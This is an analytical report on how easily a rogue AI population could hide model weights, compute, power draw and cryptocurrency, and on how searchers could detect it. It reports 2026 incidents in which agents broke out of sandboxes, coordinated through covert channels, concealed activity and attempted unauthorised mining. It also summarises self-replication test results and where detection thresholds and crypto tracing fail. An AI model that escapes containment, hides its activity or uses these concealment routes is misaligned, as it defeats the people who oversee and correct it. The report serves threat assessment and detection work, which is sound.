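# How easily a rogue AI population could hide its digital assets and its physical infrastructure

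## What it takes to hide an asset and what it takes to find one

A rogue AI population is a set of many running copies of AI systems that act together, or in parallel, outside the control of any developer, owner or government. Public accounts up to the end of November 2026 describe no such population. If one arose, it would need digital assets, such as copies of software, cryptocurrency and rented computing time, and physical assets, such as data centers, power supply, factories and shipments of parts. How hard it would be to find and stop depends a good deal on the mix, because digital and physical assets leave very different traces.

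Digital and physical assets range from a file of model weights, which is easy to hide, to a 100-megawatt data center, which is hard to hide. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. They fit on storage hardware that a person can carry. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file. The data center uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and turns nearly all of it into heat, which a large cooling plant must remove. Building and running it also involves construction crews, a chip manufacturer and someone who pays for the power.

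The contrast between digital and physical assets is not absolute, because a copy of an AI acts only when it runs on chips, and chips draw power. Every active population therefore has some physical footprint, and how easily it can hide depends on how small and how widely scattered that footprint can be.

The size of a data center can be measured in H100-equivalents or in megawatts (MW) of facility power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that researchers use as a yardstick. Facility power is the electricity the whole site draws, including cooling and losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how the parties to an AI treaty might find hidden hardware, puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or roughly a kilowatt each. At that ratio, a 100 MW site would hold about 100,000. The ratio changes as hardware improves,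 because the same computing power then needs less electricity. Megawatts are therefore the better guide to whether a utility could notice a site, and H100-equivalents to how much AI it can run.

What the assets are for also matters. Productive capacity is the plant, energy, materials and labor needed to make and maintain chips, power supply and machines. Destructive capacity is the means to cause large-scale harm, whether or not its holder can build or maintain anything. An AI population that could survive and grow with no human labor, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", needs productive capacity by definition. A population that could only do damage might never need a factory, and an argument that factories are hard to hide would not apply to it.

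### How far events have gone

The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. One agent that misbehaves for an afternoon could meet that description, but a rogue AI population is much bigger than that.

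Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of event that headlines tend to conflate. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the AI. Both have happened. The other two were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October: full escape, in which the AI runs where its developer cannot reach it, and insider infiltration, in which an AI works against an organization from a trusted position inside it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Samuel Hammond makes a similar distinction. He considers an AI truly rogue only if it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and he classes anything short of that as misbehavior.

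In one widely cited case, AI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on hundreds of agents (models that carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running code, with little human direction). Each ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no direct internet access. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), which compares the companies' own disclosures, points out that the agents got out by exploiting a vulnerability in a trusted service that fetched software packages from outside, rather than by breaking the sandbox itself. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

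The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the episode afterwards and found that the agents had formed workstreams, divided labor and shared discoveries, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, and that some had explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. This is the nearest thing on record to a population acting together. But the agents appear to have stayed on OpenAI's machines. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no agents left OpenAI's network, though it is an AI-generated summary and thin evidence by itself. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI as having lost control of a big chunk of its computing infrastructure. That is alarming, but it means that the agents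 never had to find, pay for or hide any hardware.

In most of the other well-known cases of 2026, agents broke into outside systems without having to break out of their own, because they already had internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models reached the systems of real organizations. Miner reports that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Scientific American reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and recorded 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Some of those agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

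The newest disclosures do not change this assessment much. On November 18 OpenAI described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. By late November Anthropic was publishing escape rates from a honeypot study, a controlled test built around a decoy. Neither is a full escape, and nor is any of the four groups of incidents Miner identifies for the year. Incidents, or at least reports of them, do seem to be getting more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March.

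The assets such agents have actually held were small, digital and on other people's machines. OpenAI's agents used the package service as a message board by encoding messages in directory names. Kommersant's *Как ИИ выходил из-под контроля за последний год* (a chronology in Russian, citing Reuters) reports that in the spring they had also taken over a German-language wiki to coordinate their work. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, noted unauthorized attempts at cryptocurrency mining, which is about as close as any of these cases comes to an AI raising its own money.

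Some experts object to the word "rogue". Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the Hugging Face agent was not really running amok, and an expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that poor containment is no evidence of an AI choosing to escape. A legal scholar objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* that the word suggests the companies could have done little about what happened. They are probably right about the events of July. But their objection is about motive and blame, while the definition of a rogue AI population depends on control. Software that spreads across strangers' machines is just as hard to find whether it does so out of malice or because somebody specified its goal badly.

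### Detection, identification, attribution, response

People who say that a rogue AI population would be "visible" may mean any of four things. Detection is noticing that an asset or activity exists. Identification is establishing what the asset is, such as a data center rather than a cold store. Attribution is establishing who controls it. An effective response removes the asset or makes it useless. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

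The organizations that Claude broke into learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, Kommersant reports. OpenAI also failed to notice its own model hacking its way out of the sandbox, according to Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*. The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

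Searchers can detect an asset without being able to identify it. Suppose a utility sees a customer drawing a steady 100 kilowatts day and night. Most commercial buildings use more power at some hours than at others, so this steady draw stands out. A small data center would produce it, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a cryptocurrency mine, a telephone exchange, a refrigerated warehouse or a factory with a continuous process would too.

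The Hugging Face case also shows a failure of attribution. On July 16 the company disclosed an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but it did not know whose system it was. On July 21 OpenAI said the models were its own. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* gives the same sequence. The source was identified because its owner came forward, and an AI population with no owner would have nobody to do that.

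In a Washington war game based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, the AI went conspicuously rogue and the players had the servers unplugged internationally. The essay *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity*, by one of the participants, reports that the lockdown took a few months, by which time a copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players judged that they had lost. This is an anecdote about a game, and the players' verdict relies on the assumption that the surviving copy was superintelligent. Even without that assumption, unplugging known servers does nothing to a copy that nobody has located. Published work offers little help with how to respond once a rogue AI is detected; Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave open what should follow.

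The steps also don't always come in this order. Investigators can often trace a batch of AI chips to the company that bought it without learning which building the chips are in.

### What decides whether a search succeeds

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis is about states that cheat on an agreement, but most of what makes that cheating easy or hard to find applies to any hidden asset. The main factors are the strength of the asset's signature, the number of lookalikes, the searcher's access, and time.

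A signature is a measurable trace that an asset leaves: heat, power draw, cooling equipment, a payment record. Smaller data centers leave weaker signatures. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-meter container with no cooling equipment that would look odd from outside. Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, under active concealment, even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although hiding a 100 MW data center, at the top of that range, would be difficult. These findings also apply to a rogue AI population, since a chip gives off the same heat whoever controls it. Their study leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which matters more here than it does for a treaty because a rogue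 AI population would have no reason to avoid using them.

Lookalikes are ordinary buildings, accounts or loads whose signature resembles the asset's. The weaker the signature, the more lookalikes there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At that lower size, investigators also have to distinguish the site from mid-size commercial electricity customers, who number in the millions. A test that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent sites would raise about 10 false alarms among 1,000 candidates, and inspectors could visit all of them. Among a million candidates, the same test would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and the one real site, even if the test caught it, would be somewhere among them.

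Access means what the searcher may look at and who has to agree. Searchers can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need access to the airspace to fly aircraft and a cooperative utility to get power records. The treaty research applies least well here. A government that hides a data center can close its airspace and tell its utility to keep quiet. A rogue AI population has no territory, so the state hosting its hardware would normally want to help with the search, unless that state is sheltering the AI or has not realized what it is hosting. Access is probably worse for digital assets, because the relevant records are scattered among private companies in many countries, each of which sees only its own customers. Treaty regimes also get most of their information from declarations by hardware owners. A rogue AI population would declare nothing, but other owners' declarations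 would still help, because inspectors could rule out the data centers they can account for.

Time usually makes a data center easier to find and files harder to find. A data center stays where it is, and each month brings more satellite images, more electricity bills and more former employees who might talk. Small sites have fewer former employees, which is another reason they are harder to find. Software moves faster than any investigation. When Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. OpenAI's agents had far longer, since Kommersant reports that their access widened gradually from May 12 to July 19.

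Buildings also become harder to find over the years. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that better algorithms lower the computing power a dangerous capability requires, so the smallest site worth finding keeps shrinking toward a size at which it looks like its surroundings.

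## Software copies, stored and running

A copy of an AI model can be stored as a file on a drive or run on chips. A stored copy draws no power and sends no messages, and its drive can lie unplugged in a drawer. To find the copy, a searcher has to get hold of the drive and be able to read its contents. A running copy needs chips that draw power and give off heat for as long as it runs. The visibility of a rogue AI population therefore depends far more on how many copies it is running than on how many it has stored.

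Stored copies still matter, because they would let a population recover from a crackdown like the one in the Washington war game. But a stored copy cannot run until a running copy elsewhere, a scheduled program or a person loads it onto chips. A fully dormant population would be nearly impossible to detect, but it would do nothing until something restarted it.

### How big the file is

The size of a weight file depends on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and how many bits of storage each one takes:

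file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and users round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which lowers quality somewhat. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB). At 8 bits it would take up 1,000 GB, and at 16 bits 2,000 GB. A portable drive the size of a phone can hold any of these.

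Real model files roughly fit the formula. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents copy Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion parameters, from machine to machine. The transfer was about 119 GB, or just under 8 bits per parameter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, takes up over 1,000 GB, so that version must use more than 8 bits per parameter on average. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 372 GB. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

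One trillion parameters is a round assumption, since the leading companies mostly don't disclose the sizes of their closed models. The exact size hardly affects how easily a copy could be hidden, because even a model ten times larger would take 5,000 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fit on a single large hard disk.

### What copying leaves behind

Making a copy leaves more traces than storing one. Sending 500 GB takes a little over an hour at 1 gigabit per second, and about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. Internet providers and the operators of the networks at either end can see how much data moved and between which addresses, even when the content is encrypted. If the file goes to an online storage service, the service also has an account, a payment record and the file itself, which it cannot read if the customer encrypted it first. None of them has much reason to investigate, because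 half a terabyte is also the size of an ordinary company backup or a personal video collection.

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research list the signs of a self-copying agent: large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics chips, new model-serving software, and network scanning. They also explain why defenders might miss these signs. Their agents used several different transfer tools and set up each replica differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Large model transfers are routine in companies that work with AI. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organizations take a median of 10 days to notice an intrusion, according to figures the paper cites from the security firm Mandiant.

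In a minority of the successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face and had the new machine download the weights from there instead of sending them from the first machine. The only large transfer is then a download from a popular public library, which looks like any other customer's download.

A rogue AI's network traffic may be easier to spot on household devices. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers expect an AI worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) to deliver payloads of several gigabytes to newly infected devices and to cause unusual traffic between machines. A worm that spread more slowly would be harder to notice. The payload alone may not stand out, since a TV box also receives several gigabytes when somebody watches a film, but it would be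 much more unusual for TV boxes to exchange data with each other all day.

Copies are hard to track once they escape, so research on AI treaties focuses more on containing model weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, but they see promise in keeping the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. They assume the adversary is a well-resourced state, but the approach applies equally to an AI that might try to copy itself out. It does not help with open-weight models, whose weights are already on an unknown number of private machines.

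### What self-replication tests have found

An AI population could in principle rely on human helpers to copy it, but it would be harder to stop if it could copy itself. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether current models can do this. In these tests, self-replication means getting a model's weights onto another machine and starting a working copy there.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the component skills of self-replication. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published its RepliBench test suite, which has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many components. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15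 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. AISI reports that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to replicate onto it and to keep their access. The difficulty in keeping access is probably the most important weakness for concealment, because a copy can't stay hidden on a machine it can't keep using.

Success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute adds that the gains appear only in controlled, simplified environments, and that it has no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines.

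Early tests of the whole process gave the model a lot of help. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues ran each AI system through ten trials, resetting the environment before each one. One model, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in seven, but it had direct access to the target machine from the start.

Air and colleagues removed that help in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a server that the researchers had built with one deliberate weakness, copy a model and the software needed to run it onto that server, and get the new copy to answer requests. The success rates leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

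| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 / 25 | 0% |

Leaving out refusals raises the success rate a lot for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its rate drops to 15% if those count as failures. The rate without refusals is more relevant to a rogue AI population, since an AI already trying to spread would have no reason to refuse. But the samples are small, and the gap between two of the Qwen models, at 33% and 19%, could be due to chance.

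The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next target. That was a single successful chain, and in the repeated laboratory runs with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

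The targets were easy to attack. They had none of the defensive layers of a real company's server, the login details were stored where a real server would rarely keep them, and the prompt gave the target's address. A target also needed data-center chips with enough memory to run the model, and few servers on the open internet have them. The researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with such chips is probably the main bottleneck in the real world, but they did not test that step.

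Cheap devices would get around the shortage of suitable servers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype of a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it compromises. A later paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), examines whether those machines could be household electronics. In Zhou and Freeman's tests for Anthropic, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also ran a model of about 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost around $55 each. They expect a population on such devices to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

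A separate test of the copying itself used eight simulated Android devices with an access port left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware points out that this is far from a model spreading itself across television sets. GLM-5.2 is far too big for such devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

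Claude Opus 4.6 was in a similar position in the Palisade tests. It had no access to its own weights, so it spread a smaller Qwen model instead. The best copiers in both studies left behind models less capable than themselves, and those models might be much worse at spreading further. The Qwen models in the Palisade study did copy themselves, but they needed data-center chips to do it.

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if this extrapolation holds, matching GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would not prove that a small model could spread across defended devices. The trend behind the projection is real, though. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the trajectory is the new part of the Palisade results.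 Success on Palisade's test rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

### From running copies to megawatts

Once copies are running, their number can be converted into electricity. A server loads the weights into its chips' memory once, and many streams of work then share them. Each stream has its own task and its own record of what it has read so far, and each counts as one running copy, or instance. The power the site needs is:

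facility power = (N / c) × g × 1.3 kW × 1.3

N is the number of instances running at the same time and c is the number that one server can handle, so N / c is the number of servers, each with g chips. The 1.3 kW is the power drawn by one H100 plus its share of the power used by the rest of the server. The final factor of 1.3 covers cooling and other losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives the same figure as the typical ratio of total facility power to equipment power in large data centers.

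If each server has 8 chips and runs 50 instances, 10,000 instances need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, which draw 2.08 MW. With overhead, the site needs about 2.7 MW. A million instances need 160,000 chips and about 270 MW. At both scales, each instance uses about 270 watts, roughly as much as a desktop computer under heavy load.

The figure of 1.3 kW per chip is an assumption and may be high for newer hardware. Overhead raises it to 1.69 kW per H100. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of roughly 1 kW per chip would lower the two results to 1.6 MW and 160 MW.

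The value of c is much less certain. Memory sets one limit. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 500 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the instances' working records, or 2.8 GB each if there are 50. Agents that work with very long documents would need more, so fewer would fit. At 8 bits, the model would not fit on the server. A small model leaves far more room and needs less computation for each word it produces. Speed also limits c, because adding instances to a server eventually slows all of them down.

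The figure of 50 is therefore also an assumption. The Palisade experiments give only a lower limit for one model. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, so an eight-chip server could hold at least four copies. The researchers were not trying to fit in as many copies as possible, and each copy could probably have served many streams. The table shows how the result changes with c for eight-chip servers.

| Instances per server (c) | Power per instance | 10,000 instances | 1 million instances | Instances in a 10 MW site |
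|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 kW | 34 MW | 3,400 MW | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 kW | 14 MW | 1,400 MW | 7,400 |
| 50 | 0.27 kW | 2.7 MW | 270 MW | 37,000 |
| 200 | 0.07 kW | 0.7 MW | 68 MW | 150,000 |

A population of 10,000 instances in one building could draw well above or well below 10 MW, the level at which satellites reliably find unconcealed sites, depending on how many instances each server runs, which outsiders can only guess. A million instances in one building would exceed that level in every row of the table. They could instead be split among inconspicuous 100-chip containers like the ones Koopmanschap and Barten describe. At 50 instances per server, each container would run about 625, so a million would take 1,600 containers.

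A rogue AI population would need only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Running 10,000 instances would take 1,600 chips, about 0.01% of that total, and running a million would take 160,000, about 1%. Putting 160,000 chips in one place would still be conspicuous, since the leading data center of mid-2024 had only 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same load would be easier to hide among the normal use of machines that already belong to other people, although cloud providers can see a good deal of what their customers run.

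The formula does not work for household devices, because they have no cooling plant and each adds only a little to a household's electricity bill. According to Tom's Hardware, the 15 TV boxes in the Anthropic experiment together produced 0.39 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per second. At that rate, a copy would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 25,000 words, including all its reasoning. Running 10,000 such copies would take 150,000 boxes. No electricity company would notice them, but the models would be weak and very slow, and the 15 boxes running each copy would have to exchange data constantly.

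A better graphics card makes this less extreme. Air and colleagues note that models the size of Qwen3.6-27B can run on high-end consumer cards, and a home computer running one draws about as much power as it would for a video game. So a population of a few thousand small models could plausibly exist with no site that looks odd from outside, but a population of a million models with a trillion parameters each would need data centers, its own or someone else's.

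### How fast the footprint shrinks

All these figures fall as chips improve. If computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, a plausible but assumed rate, the electricity needed for a fixed population halves about every 18 months. The million instances that need 270 MW today would need about 105 MW after two years, 26 MW after five and 10 MW after seven. Over the same seven years, the power needed for 10,000 instances would fall from 2.7 MW to 0.1 MW, small enough for the site to resemble millions of others. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.4 each year, the same reduction would take nearly ten years.

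A rogue AI population would get these savings only on new hardware. Chips it seized or rented in 2026 would still draw as much power in 2030 as they do now, and governments and manufacturers are most likely to track the newest chips.

As models improve, the same ability requires less hardware, even if chips stay the same. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-35B produced working copies, while its predecessor of the same size never did. Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as a model more than four times its size, and it ran on one older A100 chip while the larger model needed two H100s. These gains multiply with those from better hardware, so a calculation based on chips alone probably underestimates how quickly a population of fixed ability becomes harder to detect.

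But there is no particular reason to expect the population to stay fixed. It could use each gain in chip efficiency to run more copies or larger models, and its power draw would then stay level or rise. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double within days. If it doubled every three days and kept finding new devices to run on, two days of growth would offset a year of improvement in the chips.

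## Cryptocurrency and the traces it leaves

A rogue AI population that wants more computing power than it can steal has to pay for the rest, and cryptocurrency is the money it could hold most easily. Banks open accounts only for people and companies they have identified, and *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that AI agents have no legal identity of their own.

A cryptocurrency needs no bank because many computers keep copies of a shared ledger, called a blockchain, which records how much each address holds. Every address has a private key, a secret number needed to sign payments from it. The computers check that the signature is valid, but not who or what produced it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that owning a bitcoin just means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the ledger. Whoever controls the key therefore controls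 the funds, even if they are not the legal owner.

A Bitcoin key is trivial to hide because it is only 32 bytes long, about 16 billion times smaller than a 500 GB weight file. But copying the key does not copy the money, so if every member of a population held the same key, the first to spend the funds would leave none for the rest. An investigator who read the key off one machine could also empty the wallet.

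An AI running on somebody else's computer has less secure control of its money, because the operator may be able to read the key from memory. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes using a trusted execution environment to prevent this. An agent can generate its own keys inside this protected part of a chip and seal them so that not even its deployer can extract them. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, already runs language-model agents that hold their own wallets and issue tokens to fund themselves. Allen and colleagues caution that such hardware may still be vulnerable to attack, and that its users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's private key. The machine's owner can also still switch it off.

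### What a public ledger shows

Most cryptocurrency is less secret than its reputation suggests. Anyone can download the Bitcoin ledger, which shows the time, amount and addresses of every payment since 2009 but doesn't include names.

Investigators start by grouping addresses. If a single payment draws on five addresses, whoever made it probably held all five keys, so analysts treat the five as one wallet. Timing, amounts and where the change goes give further clues. These inferences can be wrong. Investigators then follow the wallet's money until some of it reaches an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually has to identify its customers.

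Cryptocurrency exchanges are an imperfect check on illicit funds. One exchange told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that it cannot technically block incoming deposits and can act only after they arrive. An AI would also have to use a stolen identity or a human helper to hold an account, so the name on it would lead investigators to a person who might know very little.

Courts can take the money even if investigators cannot identify who controls it. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property rather than its owner, so it would not matter that the owner is software. But the government still has to show which funds it is claiming and why. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* concerns cryptocurrency that North Korean IT workers allegedly earned in jobs they had obtained illegally. Financial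 News (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge granted only part of the claim and rejected the rest because the other addresses had not been "reasonably identified".

Stablecoins, tokens whose value is pegged to a currency such as the dollar, are easier to stop. Allen and colleagues point out that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. The payment systems that companies are now building for AI agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, so a rogue AI that earned money from ordinary agents would mostly receive tokens that an issuer can freeze.

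### Mixers and privacy coins

A mixing service takes in coins from many customers and pays out matching amounts, so the ledger no longer shows which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. A coinjoin gets a similar result by combining coins from different sources into a single transaction.

Like a small data center, a payment sent through a mixer is easier to hide when there are many others like it. A $1,000 payment is hard to pick out in a pool that handles $10 million a day, but a $100 million payment stands out. After a thief took $477 million from the collapsing exchange FTX in 2022, sources quoted in Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* thought the sum might be too large to hide.

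Mixing also doesn't always make funds untraceable. According to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*, thieves put the Harmony funds through the mixer Tornado Cash and then left them untouched. When the money moved again, the analysis firm Elliptic traced it through complex chains of transactions to two exchanges, which froze part of it.

Privacy coins hide more than other cryptocurrencies. Zcash, for example, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a payment is valid without revealing the sender, the recipient or the amount. An observer may still be able to trace money by matching the amounts and times at which it enters and leaves Zcash. Large sums are also conspicuous because the market for privacy coins is small.

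| Form of money | What the ledger shows | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin (USDC, USDT) | Addresses, amounts, times | The issuer |
| Bitcoin or ether held at an exchange | The exchange's deposits and withdrawals | The exchange, which also has the customer's details |
| Bitcoin or ether under the holder's own key | Addresses, amounts, times | Nobody without the key |
| Bitcoin after a coinjoin | The payment, without a clear link from sender to recipient | Nobody without the key |
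| Zcash in private transactions | That a valid payment took place | Nobody without the key |

Tracing probably works best on large sums that move quickly. Most of the published evidence concerns big thefts, since few people pay for an investigation into $5,000, and much of it comes from firms that sell tracing services. It is much less clear how often investigators lose track of small sums that move slowly, which is the case that matters most for a small AI population.

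### Three large cases

The largest seizure so far involves the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. US prosecutors accuse its chairman, Chen Zhi, of running scam compounds with forced labor. On October 14, 2025, the Justice Department filed a claim to 127,271 bitcoin that were already in US custody. Baker McKenzie (2025) valued them at about $15 billion and called the claim the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Davis+Gilbert's *Byteing Back* (2026) reports that Chen was later arrested and sent to China, while the claim to the coins continued in a Brooklyn court. Bitcoin has no issuer who could have frozen these coins, so tracing them was not enough to seize them. The government must also have obtained the keys or the cooperation of someone who held them.

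In the second case, investigators stopped about half of the money. On October 29, 2026, thieves took roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. By November 23, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion and was claiming $1.1 billion of this in court, according to that day's Justice Department announcement, reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. A Secret Service official says investigators froze funds within minutes. Token issuers did most of the freezing, about $2.85 billion, according to Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*.

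The rest of the stolen funds are publicly visible, but nobody can move them without the keys. On November 17 the thieves' main known wallets still held 527,521 ether and 18,362 bitcoin, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026). These were worth roughly $2.2 billion at that month's prices. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that over $600 million has passed through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without identifying its customers, though some funds may have gone through more than once. Another $342 million went through a coinjoin service. A THORChain co-founder replied on X: "It's not laundering if you can track where it went!!!" He is right that the funds can be tracked, but tracking them does not return them to Binance.

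The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft, but North Korea denies it. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "We don't know if it's North Korea." The issuers did not need to know who was responsible to freeze funds.

In the third case, investigators traced the stolen coins but lost track of most of them. Thieves took about $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget on September 24, 2026. CoinGape, citing the analysis firm Arkham, reports that they sent 2,267 bitcoin, worth $161 million, through mixers and coinjoins over 11 days from November 6. Observers lost track of about 98% of the bitcoin, at some $15 million a day, and only 35 bitcoin remained in the known wallets. CoinGape is a trade news site and its figures cover only the bitcoin, but an earlier theft followed a similar pattern. After hackers stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, they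 took 10 days to convert all the stolen ether, according to Newsio's *THORChain at crossroads*.

These cases apply only partly to a rogue AI population. North Korea can shelter its launderers from arrest, and an AI could not do the same for people who helped it. But North Korea wants ordinary money, and iProUP's *Cómo funciona el circuito para blanquear las cripto robadas a Binance* (in Spanish) reports that it still needs a broker to exchange its cryptocurrency, which could take months or years. An AI that spent its cryptocurrency directly could skip that step, where tracing works best. It could also afford heavy losses, since a tenth of the remaining Binance money would still be over $300 million.

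### How much illicit money moves unseen

So much illicit cryptocurrency already changes hands that a rogue AI's spending would be hard to notice. Illicit wallets received at least $154 billion in 2025, up 162% from the year before, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). TRM Labs' *Crypto crime* puts the year's total at $158 billion, and illicit activity at 1.2% of the volume that the firm could attribute to anyone.

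Both firms count only the wallets they have identified as illicit, and both expect their figures to rise, so the closeness of their totals doesn't mean that either is complete. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, a year after first publishing it. The firm's first figure for 2024 was $40.9 billion, but the 162% increase it reported for 2025 implies that the 2024 total was about $59 billion. TRM's estimate for 2023 rose from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. If the 2025 totals grow by the same proportion as those for 2023 did, both will exceed $260 billion.

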